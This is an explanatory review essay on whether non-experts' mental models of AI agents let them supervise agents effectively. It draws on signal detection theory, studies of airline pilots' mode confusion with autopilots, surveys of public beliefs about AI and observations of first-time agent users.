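# Do Non-Experts' Mental Models of AI Agents Support Effective Supervision?

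## What supervising an AI agent requires, and how to measure success

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person and pursues it through many actions, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent can book, send, delete and pay, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone has read its output. Many people who use agents for shopping, travel or paperwork are non-expert overseers, meaning they have no training in how these systems work and often no expertise in the task either. Researchers study whether these people's mental models of an agent help them catch its failures, and whether a short explanation of how the agent works would help them catch more or mostly make them trust it more.

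Suppose a woman in Seattle asks an agent to buy her family aquarium tickets for Saturday. The aquarium charges Washington residents less if they tick a box on its website, but her request does not mention where she lives. The agent leaves the box empty, puts full-price tickets in the basket and asks her to approve the payment. Because the day and the number of tickets are right and the total looks plausible, she approves the payment and overpays.

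The purchase is made up, but the agent's wrong assumption comes from a real test. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve participants used a web-browsing agent to compare ticket prices at the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed they were out-of-state visitors, and only two of them noticed, although all twelve worked at a large technology firm and were familiar with agents.

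### The four tasks of supervision

The buyer has to predict, notice, diagnose and intervene, and she can fail at any of these while doing the others well.

A user can act on her predictions before the agent starts. If she expects it to use the website's defaults for any details she leaves out, she can add "we live in Seattle" to her request or make a note to check the ticket type before paying. Without that expectation, she has no reason to do either.

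Noticing means realizing, during or after the run, that something is wrong. In this case the only evidence is an empty box on one of the many pages the agent opened. Most agents show their users a trace, a record of steps, reasons and screenshots, and it may well include a picture of that page. She would still have to open the picture and see why the empty box matters.

Suppose the total does strike her as high. She then has to diagnose the cause, which could be a booking fee, a reseller's markup, an adult ticket for a small child, or the residency box. Each calls for a different correction. If she guesses wrong, she may tell the agent to find another seller and get the same full-price tickets from somewhere else.

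To intervene, she needs a way to stop or redirect the agent, enough time before the payment goes through, and an agent that does what she then asks. The last condition may not be met. When the two participants who noticed the aquarium error asked for resident prices, the agent failed to supply them. She also needs to know what the agent is currently doing or waiting for. Even airline pilots sometimes misjudge what their automation is doing, an error researchers call mode confusion.

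*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, uses a coarser division. It separates monitoring, meaning what the overseer must know and notice, from intervention, meaning the overseer's power to stop or change what the system does. Prediction, noticing and diagnosis all fall under monitoring. In this framework, monitoring can fail either because the relevant cue is inaccessible, hard to observe or too late, or because the person misses a cue in plain view. Better knowledge of the agent can help people pick up visible cues and, within limits, can also make up for a poor display. For example, a buyer who expects the agent to make assumptions silently can look for the box, or ask the agent what it assumed, even if the display does not volunteer the information.

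### Ignorance of the agent and ignorance of the task

The woman in Seattle knows that she lives in Washington and may know that the aquarium has a resident price, but she does not realise that the agent will settle an open question by default and carry on. Her brother, who moved from Ohio last month, might have the opposite problem. He understands agents well and expects them to fill gaps, but he has never heard of resident tickets, so he does not know that there was a gap. An explanation of how agents work might have saved her the money, but it would give him little more than a general suspicion that the agent had filled a gap somewhere.

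Institutions usually try to cover at least one of these gaps when they set up oversight. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the role typically goes to domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or to oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Someone using a shopping agent at home may have neither kind of expertise.

The distinction matters when interpreting experiments, because a participant who misses an error may lack knowledge of the agent, the task, or both. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by planting errors that nearly anyone can recognise. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) put spelling and grammar mistakes into an AI writing assistant's suggestions because such mistakes are clear, easy to fix and leave little room for dispute. If people let those mistakes through, lack of expertise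 in the task is unlikely to be the reason. However, this makes the experiment less realistic, since an agent's failures in real use are seldom as easy to recognise as a misspelt word.

### Mental models, and how to test them

A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, which the person uses to predict and explain what the system does. In *Design of Graphic Displays in Computerized Systems*, Bennett (1985) defined a user's mental model as the knowledge or beliefs that the user draws on to operate a system, including its inner workings, the tasks it can accomplish and how to accomplish them. Because the definition includes beliefs, a mental model can be wrong and still guide how a person uses the system. People's mental models are also usually incomplete.

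Rismani and colleagues distinguish functional from structural models, as does much of the later research. A functional model is knowledge of what a system does and how to use it, and a structural model adds knowledge of how the system works inside. For the ticket agent, a functional model would include knowing that it can open websites and fill in forms, that the user can take over the browser, and that it asks for approval before paying. A structural model would also include knowing that a language model chooses each next action from the text of the request and the content of the current page, and that it has no information about where the user lives unless the request or the page provides it.

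Ticket buyers can't be expected to take a course on language models, so the realistic option is a simplified causal model, a short account of which inputs and internal steps produce the system's behaviour. For this agent, it might say: "The agent works only from your request and the pages it opens. Where your request leaves a choice open, it usually keeps the website's default and carries on without asking." This account leaves out almost everything about how the agent works, but it includes the causal link that produced the overpayment, which a much longer explanation could easily miss.

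Researchers have a few ways to find out what model a person holds, none very satisfying alone. They can describe a new situation, such as a request that gives no date, and ask the person to predict what the agent will do. They can show something the agent did, such as choosing certain tickets, and ask the person to explain why. Or they can ask knowledge questions. Rismani and colleagues gave their participants seven of these after an instructional video. One was whether the assistant would offer suggestions automatically whenever the user stopped typing. It would not, which a person with a functional model should know. Another was whether the text in a separate instruction box went to a different language model from the text in the editor. It did not, which only the video on the system's inner workings had covered. Most questions offered the answers "True", "False" and "I don't know".

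Knowledge questions are quick to ask and easy to score, but they mostly test whether people remember the lesson. A person can answer all seven correctly and never think of the answers again while working. Asking for predictions and explanations comes closer to how an overseer has to use a mental model, though the results depend heavily on which situations the researcher picks.

Researchers can also infer a person's mental model indirectly, from performance. Bennett trained 44 students to search a database of sounds with one of two graphic displays, then tested them all on a third display that used only letters and numbers. For sounds that varied in pitch and loudness, students who had trained with one box per sound took an average of 89 seconds in the later trials, compared with 104 for the others. Bennett read this as a sign that the two training displays had produced different mental models.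 That inference is reasonable in Bennett's study, but it would be circular for the question of supervision, because if good detection counts as proof of a good mental model, no experiment can show whether a good mental model leads to good detection. Researchers therefore have to test the mental model and the supervision separately.

### Two expectations

Understanding how a system produces its behaviour should help people detect its errors, because they can work out where it will go wrong and look there. Research on system safety has long supported this view. Rismani and colleagues cite adaptive cruise control, where drivers who understand the operating logic override unsafe behaviour better than drivers who know only the controls. *Tell me more?*, an often-cited experiment on AI systems, taught people how a music recommender produced its recommendations. Participants quickly built sound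 mental models of it, and those whose models improved most were more successful at getting it to work to their satisfaction. This result is encouraging, but adjusting a playlist to your taste is a different task from catching an error you were not looking for.

The rival expectation is that an explanation mainly raises trust. The system seems familiar and its behaviour reasonable, so the overseer relaxes without getting any better at telling good work from bad. Rismani and colleagues expected the first outcome, but their results were closer to the second. Participants who learned how the writing assistant worked found it easier to use but handed in letters with more grammatical errors.

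Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will perform well, while overreliance is the behaviour of accepting the system's work when it is wrong. A person may trust an agent highly and still check every basket before paying, and a person who distrusts it may approve everything out of tiredness. More trust is also the right response to a better agent. The useful concept is what *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) calls warranted trust, which includes the ability to judge when to rely on a system's outputs and when to reject them. A questionnaire about how much people trust an agent cannot show whether they have that ability.

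European law relies on the first expectation. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in such a way that human overseers can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. The rule thus assumes that a suitable overseer, with suitable help, can understand the system well enough to catch its failures. It does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and at 2 August 2028 for AI that counts as high-risk under EU product legislation. An agent that buys museum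 tickets would ordinarily fall into neither category, so its user gets no such protection, but developers make the same assumption whenever they give customers an approval button.

Checking whether the assumption holds requires a standard for effective oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts human oversight as effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, such as by preventing harm. A signature or a correct quiz answer is not enough by that standard. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue more specifically that oversight depends on detecting errors reliably, and they propose a statistical tool for measuring how reliably people detect them.

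### Signal detection

Signal detection theory can measure how well a person supervises an agent. Psychologists first applied it to perception, for example to measure how well a listener can tell a faint tone from silence. It applies whenever a person must sort cases into two kinds on uncertain evidence. In supervision, the "signal" is a fault in the agent's work, and the overseer's "yes" is an objection.

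Two rates describe the overseer's performance. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty runs that the overseer rejects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound runs that the overseer rejects. In the theory, every run arouses some amount of suspicion. Faulty runs arouse more on average, but some sound runs look worse than some faulty ones. The overseer sets a threshold and rejects every run that arouses more suspicion than that.

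Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion that faulty runs arouse and the average that sound runs arouse, in units of standard deviation. The response criterion, c, is the position of the line, as a distance from the midpoint between those two averages. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study in which language models rather than people do the overseeing, explain the pair in much the same way: a large d′ means that bad work looks clearly different from good work, and c reflects how bad a piece of work must look before the overseer turns it down. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

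d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the overseer cannot tell faulty work from sound work at all. The value of c is positive when the overseer leans towards approving and negative when the overseer leans towards objecting.

The following example uses invented figures. An overseer reviews 100 runs of the ticket agent, 20 of them faulty. With no explanation, she catches 12 of the 20 faulty runs and wrongly rejects 16 of the 80 sound ones. Her hit rate is 0.60 and her false-alarm rate is 0.20, so d′ = 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09, and c = −½(0.25 − 0.84) = 0.29. She is right about 12 faulty runs and 64 sound ones, so her accuracy is 76%. The table compares these results with hers after two different explanations, one that only raises her trust and one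 that gives her information she can use.

| | Faulty runs caught (of 20) | Sound runs wrongly rejected (of 80) | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 12 | 16 | 1.09 | 0.29 | 76% |
| Trust-raising explanation | 8 | 8 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 80% |
| Useful explanation | 15 | 12 | 1.71 | 0.18 | 83% |

After the trust-raising explanation, her accuracy rises four points to 80%, but she misses 12 failures instead of 8. Sound runs outnumber faulty ones four to one, so by objecting less she gains 8 correct approvals and loses 4 catches, and accuracy counts each of these the same. Her d′ has barely moved, so she tells good work from bad about as well as before, but she now wants more evidence before she objects. A person who approved all 100 runs without opening any would also score 80%.

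The useful explanation also raises accuracy, and by slightly more. Someone looking only at the accuracy column would conclude that both explanations work and that the useful one works slightly better.

Whether the trust-raising explanation did harm depends on how bad a missed fault is compared with a wrongful rejection. A wrongful rejection can be counted as one unit of harm, such as the few minutes it takes to recheck a correct basket. If a missed fault also counts as one unit, her errors total 24 units without the explanation and 20 with it, so the explanation helped. At two units per missed fault, both totals are 32. At four units, a reasonable figure for non-refundable tickets, the total is 48 without the explanation and 56 with it, so the explanation did harm. The useful explanation gives the lowest total in all three cases.

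*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best place for the line depends on how common faults are, the overseer's sensitivity, and the value of each outcome. If only errors carry a penalty, the best c is ln(β)/d′, where β is the ratio of sound to faulty runs multiplied by the penalty for a false alarm relative to a miss. For an overseer with a d′ of 1.09 and equal penalties, β is 4 and the best c is about 1.27. This maximises her accuracy, at 82%, but she catches only about 5 of the 20 faulty runs. If the penalty for a miss is four times that for a false alarm, β is 1 and the best c is 0. She then catches about 14 faulty runs, but she wrongly rejects about 23 sound ones and her accuracy falls to 71%.

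When an agent improves and errors become rare, an overseer should object less readily, so a rise in c is not a fault in itself. The only bias *Article 14* names is automation bias, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that measures against it may lead overseers to make the opposite mistake and discount AI output too heavily. That would lower c without changing d′.

People's criteria do shift in this way without a significant change in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, either alone or with different kinds of help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. Compared with people who had no AI, it was 0.19 lower for those who received only a recommendation and 0.34 lower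 for those who also received an explanation. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. If this carries over to agents, task expertise will help overseers see faults but won't stop an interface from shifting their criterion. That is uncertain because the experiment measured the criterion for saying that a theme was present, not for objecting to the AI.

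Distinguishing sensitivity from criterion also matters for choosing a remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in criterion, and the remedies based on this finding would not work against a loss of sensitivity. Similarly, an overseer who has stopped objecting may need a reminder of the consequences of missing a fault, while one who cannot see the faults needs a better explanation of the agent or a better display.

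These measures have weaknesses. Stanislaw and Todorov note that d′ is independent of the criterion only if suspicion is normally distributed, with equal spread, for both faulty and sound runs, and that yes-or-no judgements can't be used to check this. Equal spread seems doubtful for agents, whose faults range from obvious to nearly undetectable. Small samples are a worse problem in practice. One overseer with 20 faulty and 80 sound runs yields a d′ with a standard error of about a third, so even the gap between 1.09 and 1.71 could be due to chance unless a study pools many people. And if someone catches all 20 faults, z(1) is infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of faulty and sound runs, before calculating the rates.

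Signal detection also measures only noticing. A buyer who rejects the aquarium basket because she mistakenly thinks the date is wrong still scores a hit. Chen and colleagues therefore record separately whether a rejection names the requirement that the work violated, which they call a right-reason hit. The same count would roughly test diagnosis in people. Measuring intervention also requires checking whether the final result was correct. All of these measures require agreement about which runs are faulty. Langer and colleagues make this point about unfair outputs, where someone must first choose a standard of fairness. It also applies to errands, since the same basket of full-price tickets is a mistake for a family from Seattle but correct for one from Ohio.

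## How people form mental models of automated systems

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* distinguishes the mental model people have before using an AI system, which rests mostly on prior beliefs, from the one they have after some experience with it. Unlike pilots, non-expert overseers get no training between these two stages. People can form mistaken beliefs at any stage, and ordinary use is surprisingly bad at correcting them.

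### Analogies and earlier tools

People use familiar systems to make sense of new ones. *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development* (Hoefer, 2025) describes a test of a calendar that used a language model to turn spoken accounts of a person's day into entries. The calendar handled long, rambling accounts well, even when events were out of order, but some of the 18 participants gave it one short statement at a time. One felt rushed because they were used to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, prompting people who pause. Another knew Zoom's automatic transcripts and assumed the calendar also required people to "speak like a computer". The computer science students were the most cautious, while people with less technical experience were more willing to experiment. This is only an impression from 18 people, but it suggests that technical experience can also leave people with outdated analogies.

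People also mix analogies. In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (2024), children explained ChatGPT as "an advanced Alexa" or as something like Google, but compared it to a calculator when it had to do arithmetic. One girl found a wrong answer "very shocking" because she had thought a mathematical error impossible. The study calls this a pastiche model, a mental model assembled from two or more analogies that may contradict each other. A pastiche can work quite well day to day, since each analogy covers its own kind of question, but it causes problems when someone applies the calculator analogy to a system that does not do arithmetic the way a calculator does.

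Applying a rule learned from another tool to an agent can cause harm. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of .gitignore, a file that lists what the version-control program Git should leave out of a project's history. A user who believes that a coding agent also cannot read the listed files may unintentionally send sensitive data to an outside company.

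### What training adds

Airline pilots receive far more instruction than any agent user is likely to get, so the gaps that remain in their knowledge are informative. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied pilots of the Boeing 737-300, whose flight management system can fly a whole route by itself. Pilots type the planned route into the control display unit, a keyboard with a screen, and use the knobs and switches of the mode control panel for immediate changes, such as a new altitude or heading.

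Sarter observed 15 simulator sessions in which ten crews, all experienced on other aircraft, were learning to fly one that was new to them. She recorded how they carried out each task and listened to their answers when the instructor stopped the simulation to ask questions, so she could compare what the pilots could do with what they could explain. Trouble with the basics, such as entering data in the right format, almost disappeared after the early sessions. In the later ones, the pilots' errors and questions concerned how the parts of the system worked together. Some had learned "recipes", sequences of inputs that produced the right result, but could not explain why they worked.

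Some pilots could also state a fact correctly and then fail to use it, which Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge. A pilot might accurately describe what the autothrottle, the system that controls engine thrust, does during take-off and climb, but not know what to do when a take-off had to be aborted. *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results* (Javaux, 1998) traces this difficulty to a change in the autothrottle's behaviour at 64 knots. Above that speed, pulling the thrust levers back to idle also disconnects the autothrottle. Below it, the autothrottle stays connected and moves the levers forward again as soon as the pilot lets go. Pilots usually practise aborting at high speed, so the procedure they learn is correct for every abort they have rehearsed, and a quiz about normal take-offs would not have revealed the gap.

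The training made some gaps in pilots' understanding harder to find. Most crews had one pilot who already knew highly automated cockpits and one who did not, and the newcomer sometimes held back questions for fear of slowing the session.

### What use confirms and what it never tests

Sarter and Woods also sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline. The 135 who replied averaged 944 hours on the aircraft, yet 67% agreed that its automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Among the 19 who had flown a similar cockpit before, the figures were 42% and 11%. That experience seems to help, though 19 is a small group. The 15% response rate is a bigger problem, because pilots who had trouble with the automation were probably more likely to reply.

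The largest group of accounts concerned the mode that calculates and flies the aircraft's climb and descent. In one case, controllers told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the pilots did not change the cruising altitude they had entered in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. Once the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path, which set off an air traffic control alert. The same routine would have worked if controllers had not changed the altitude during the climb.

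In both the survey and the training sessions, pilots also regarded the mode control panel and the route computer as two systems rather than parts of one. They thought they could "escape" to the panel when programming the route became too complicated or time ran short. But the altitude set on the panel limits the programmed descent. If pilots forget to dial in a lower altitude, the aircraft stays at cruising height, whatever route they have entered. Pilots who think the two are separate have no reason to check one while using the other. But a pilot who sets both out of habit can hold this belief for years without seeing any evidence against it.

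Most of the serious difficulties arose in non-standard situations like these, which partly explains why pilots did not learn to avoid them. Normal flights do not test the faulty part of a pilot's mental model, and when an abnormal flight does, the pilot can often work around the problem. One crew could not get the aircraft out of its approach mode when a controller suddenly asked for a level turn, so they switched off all the automatic flight systems. This was sensible, but it also removed any immediate need to find out why the mode would not disengage.

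Weak feedback hides other mistakes. The information pilots needed was usually in the cockpit, but they had to assemble it from several displays and pages while flying. When the computer rejected an entry, it displayed "Invalid Entry", which did not help them find the correct format. Sarter and Woods add that people tend to overestimate how much they know, especially about devices that show little of what they are doing. This is plausible and would explain why pilots did not look for gaps in their knowledge, but neither the survey nor the training observations measured it. Sarter and Woods later tested pilots' knowledge more directly in a simulator experiment.

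### How rules lose their exceptions

Javaux, a psychologist at the University of Liège, wanted to explain why pilots' knowledge has gaps in some places and not others. He began by listing all the rules for when four of the 737's autopilot modes switch on, switch off or become ready to engage. There were 44, and he estimated that the whole autopilot had well over a hundred. The operations manual was incomplete and in places wrong, so pilots could not have learned all the rules from it, and Javaux had to fill them in from simulator sessions and interviews with instructors and a maintenance engineer.

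His main idea, which he calls frequential simplification, is that people forget conditions that are almost always met. For example, a pilot presses a switch to hold the aircraft at its present altitude. The switch works only if the autopilot is not already following the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Since pilots nearly always press it at other times, they remember the rule as "press the switch to hold altitude". When a controller then asks for a level-off during the final approach, the pilot presses the switch repeatedly without result. People can also entirely forget rules that seldom apply. Some pilots did not know, for instance, that the autopilot changes mode by itself if the aircraft's speed falls too far below its target.

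People also merge similar rules into a general one and apply it too widely, which Javaux calls inferential simplification. In several climbing modes, the autopilot levels the aircraft off as it nears the target altitude, and pilots expect the same in a go-around, the climb that follows an abandoned landing. But in a go-around, the autopilot does this only if the target was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the climb began and the tail is trimmed suitably. Because both conditions are usually met and go-arounds are rare, frequential simplification also removes these conditions from the pilot's mental model. The resulting rule seems well supported, but in the rare case that either condition isn't met, the aircraft climbs through its target altitude.

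The same process could easily mislead the user of a shopping agent. A website's default settings suit most buyers most of the time. After 20 good purchases, a user may conclude that the agent fills in forms correctly, when in fact it does so only if the default suits her. Her model's predictions are right nearly every time, so she has little reason to doubt it when she reaches the aquarium's website.

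Javaux also tried to express the difficulty of a rule as a number. His "syntactical complexity" is the average number of conditions a pilot has to check before knowing whether the rule applies. For a rule with three conditions that must all be true, he gets 1.75. The pilot always checks one condition. If each is as likely to be true as false, and the pilot stops at the first false one, a second check is necessary half the time and a third a quarter of the time:

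1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75

Three rules scored especially high, including the conditions on leaving approach mode that had troubled pilots in Sarter and Woods's survey. Yet Javaux concluded that the measure could not predict which errors pilots would make or which conditions they would forget. He attributed this partly to scoring each rule in isolation, when similar rules affect how people remember each one. The measure also ignores how often each condition is met in practice, even though his own theory treats this frequency as the main cause of forgetting.

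The two kinds of simplification fared better. Javaux combined them with two other sources of error: rules that require the pilot to carry out another rule first, and poorly designed controls and displays. Together, the four accounted for most, if not all, of the difficulties that instructors or earlier studies had reported. He also predicted a few difficulties that nobody had mentioned, and instructors at the airline Sabena confirmed them. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because Javaux knew many of the errors before he built the explanation, his frequencies came from instructors' impressions, and he gives no count of predictions that failed. He called the results preliminary and planned to test them on pilots.

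### What the public believes about AI

Members of the public have had no formal training in how AI works, and many of their beliefs about it are wrong at a basic level. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reports a US poll in which the Searchlight Institute asked people what an AI tool does when given a question. Only 28% answered correctly that it predicts the next words from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looked up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human wrote the reply. Regular users did no better, with 27% answering correctly and 44% choosing the database.

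Some of those who chose the database may have been thinking of chatbots that search the web before they answer. Still, the poll fits the evidence from cockpit studies that using a system does not by itself correct a person's mental model of it. The mistake matters for supervision because it leads people to expect the wrong failures. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a database will be prepared for missing or outdated answers, but not for the chatbot to make one up.

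Students seem to know more about what AI is used for than how it works. Ganguly, Garika and Johri (2026), in *Uncovering Students' Mental Models of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, collected 64 concept maps, diagrams of linked ideas, from undergraduates on a technology ethics course. They sorted the maps into five types, including maps centred on the technical process, on AI as an educational tool and on its consequences. Most of the knowledge in the maps was declarative, such as the names of tools and what people use them for. The maps contained little procedural knowledge of how the technology works, and little conditional knowledge of when and why to use it or not. The shortage of conditional knowledge is discouraging because overseers rely heavily on it. But concept maps lend themselves to naming things, so students may know more about when to distrust AI than they drew.

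*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI. Some tested understanding of one particular system, while others probed lay theories of AI in general. The choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of mental models. The review also found the usual division into functional and structural models too narrow, because many studies dealt with analogies or with AI as a kind of person. A poll, a concept map and a prediction test may therefore give quite different pictures of the same user's mental model.

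### First encounters with agents

Many people will come to agents with a chatbot in mind. When Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked US adults in February 2026 which technology they first associated with AI, chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Robots and science fiction came to mind for 8%.

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use an AI agent for the first time. Most already used chatbots and similar tools frequently. In an hour-long video call, each participant attempted two tasks with either Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI has since built into ChatGPT, or Manus, a general-purpose agent that can handle files and run programs. Each task was to plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a ten-minute talk, or decide how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Participants thought aloud,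 and the interviewer periodically asked what they believed was happening and what they expected next.

Most people completed the tasks reasonably well and liked the agents, but the researchers identified five barriers:

- The agents' behaviour did not match users' mental models.
- The agents asked for trust, for example by requesting account logins, before users had grounds for it.
- They did not adapt to how closely each person wanted to be involved.
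- They produced too much output to follow, and users struggled to put their own wishes into words.
- They were bad at recognising their own limits and failures.

From the first request, participants' mental models did not match how the agent behaved. Some participants typed only the first step of a task, expecting to continue from there, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others wrote long instructions to prevent every possible mistake. Shome and colleagues call this uncertainty "prompt gambling". One participant said of the agent, "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it", which also explains why the residency box at the aquarium stayed empty.

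Misunderstandings continued once the agents were running. Operator repeatedly asked people to press "Take Over" and sign in to Google Slides so it could continue. Some thought it was asking them to make the slides themselves. "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me," one complained. Others revised their models as they went, and one came to treat the agent like an administrative assistant. But people mostly learned from outcomes, by trial and error, and their understanding remained incomplete and specific to the task.

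Weak feedback was as much of a problem here as in the cockpit. Fourteen of the 31 users encountered at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked automated visitors. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users did not realise anything had failed. Some blamed the website or their computer's security settings. One blamed "my own ignorance of the platform", and users who blame themselves for an agent's failure learn nothing about when it fails.

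The study did not score participants' mental models or count how many faults they caught, so it cannot show how much a wrong mental model reduces fault detection. It also covers only participants' first hour or so with two products, and newer agents will have removed some of the difficulties. Shome and colleagues expect that too, but argue that people will still have to delegate, oversee, intervene and recover from errors however good agents become.

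### Why an agent is harder to model than an autopilot

Javaux could write down the rules of the 737's autopilot, complicated as they are, but nobody can do this for a language model. Hoefer points out that designers used to understand their own systems fully and only had to convey that understanding to users, but designers of products built on language models have no complete account to convey.

An agent may also handle the same request differently on two occasions, whereas a pilot who presses the altitude switch during an approach and sees nothing happen can rely on the same result next time. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) notes that an agent's behaviour is also sensitive to wording and context. A few successful trials are therefore weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent fills in a certain kind of form correctly nine times in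 ten, and each run is independent of the others, a user who watches five runs has a 59% chance of seeing no error (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

Frequent updates can make even a correct mental model outdated. A company can replace the language model behind a product without changing the interface. Hoefer cites research in which users had learned early on how little Siri and Alexa could do and did not test the limits again after the assistants improved. Pilots have had a milder form of this problem. During Sarter and Woods's survey, the airline's aircraft ran three slightly different versions of the flight management software, and pilots submitted 54 reports of data-entry trouble, many about formats that worked in one version but not in another.

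An autopilot has a fixed set of modes, but an agent can choose methods its user has never considered. One of Shome's participants was surprised that Manus built slides in HTML, the code used for web pages. People cannot easily oversee work done with unfamiliar tools, and they are unlikely to have expectations about how it might go wrong. Bansal and colleagues add that agents may split a task into many steps, sometimes shared among several agents, which makes the process even harder to follow.

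Finally, agents use ordinary language, which encourages people to think of them as human. One user of Hoefer's calendar pictured "a friendly, helpful little guy in the computer". Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that neither conventional software nor a human colleague is a good guide to systems that are superhuman at some tasks and fail unexpectedly at others. A human assistant who could plan a family's whole weekend would probably ask where they lived, but an agent might not. Thinking of a system as human can also keep people from correcting a faulty mental model. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of long-term users of language models, describes people who switch between seeing the system as a tool and seeing it as a person, which helps them keep relying on it. They can forgive an error as a person's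 slip when they would have considered it a defect in a tool, and so still believe that the system is reliable.

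## How pilots lose track of what their automation is doing

Even a pilot who knows every rule of an autopilot has to know which rules currently apply. That depends on the autopilot's mode, and modern autopilots often change mode without a command from the pilot. Crews who miss a mode change can badly misjudge what the aircraft will do next, and a few such misjudgements have ended in crashes.

### Modes and surprises

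A mode is a state that determines how a system responds to a given input or event. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give the example of a universal remote control. Someone watching a videotape gets a phone call and presses "mute", but the sound stays on because the remote is still in video recorder mode, in which the mute button does nothing. The viewer should have pressed "TV" first. The remote doesn't show its current mode, so the viewer has to remember which mode button they pressed last.

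Mode confusion means believing that a system is in one mode when it is in another, or misunderstanding what it does in its current mode. Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit in which pilots use the same window to enter either a vertical speed or an angle of descent, so a descent of 2,500 feet a minute looks almost the same as one of 2.5 degrees. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree path loses only about 620 feet a minute, so a pilot who intends that path but is in vertical speed mode may descend about four times as fast as intended.

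Some mode changes are indirect, meaning that the operator did not directly command them at that moment. An autopilot may change mode because the aircraft has reached a target altitude, because its speed has become unsafe, or because the pilot has pressed something for another purpose. Degani, who studies how people use automation, experienced an indirect mode change in his own car. One rainy night, he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, forgetting that the cruise control was on. He took his exit and lifted his foot, expecting to coast to a slow turn. When his speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over again and the car surged into a usually busy intersection, which luckily was empty.

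This was an automation surprise, which happens when automation does something its operator did not expect, often while working as designed. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) find that such surprises are most likely when automation acts without a command just beforehand, its users have gaps in their mental models, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

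Degani's mental model of cruise control was probably fine, but he lacked feedback, because the switches looked the same whether the system was engaged or merely on. Andre and Degani argue that predicting what a machine will do requires a complete and accurate model of its states, awareness of the events that change them, and some way to keep track of the current state. They conclude that even a driver with a perfect model could not have told from the controls whether the car would slow down or speed up. A driver who remembered setting the cruise control would have known, but they do not let the driver rely on memory. That standard is strict, but sensible for anything that people use while tired or distracted.

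When automation acts by itself, failing to step in becomes an error too. Sarter and Woods point out that early research on mode errors dealt with devices such as word processors, where nothing went wrong until a confused user did something. With an autopilot, harm can occur while the pilot does nothing.

### An aircraft that climbs past its target

Degani and Heymann's *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* analyses a case of mode confusion that a pilot reported to NASA's confidential incident database. The aircraft was levelling off at 27,000 feet and had just passed 26,500 when a controller told the crew to descend to 24,000. The first officer dialled in 24,000, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute. No warning sounded, and neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was by then 28,500 feet. At that rate, the climb from 26,500 feet must have taken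 more than six minutes.

A state machine, which lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another, can show what happened. Suppose a pilot selects 9,000 feet and starts a climb at a constant vertical speed. Shortly before 9,000 feet, the autopilot switches by itself from climb to capture, in which it gradually levels off. At 9,000 feet it switches to hold and keeps the aircraft level. The pilot may select a new altitude at any time, and the table shows in simplified form what happens when they do.

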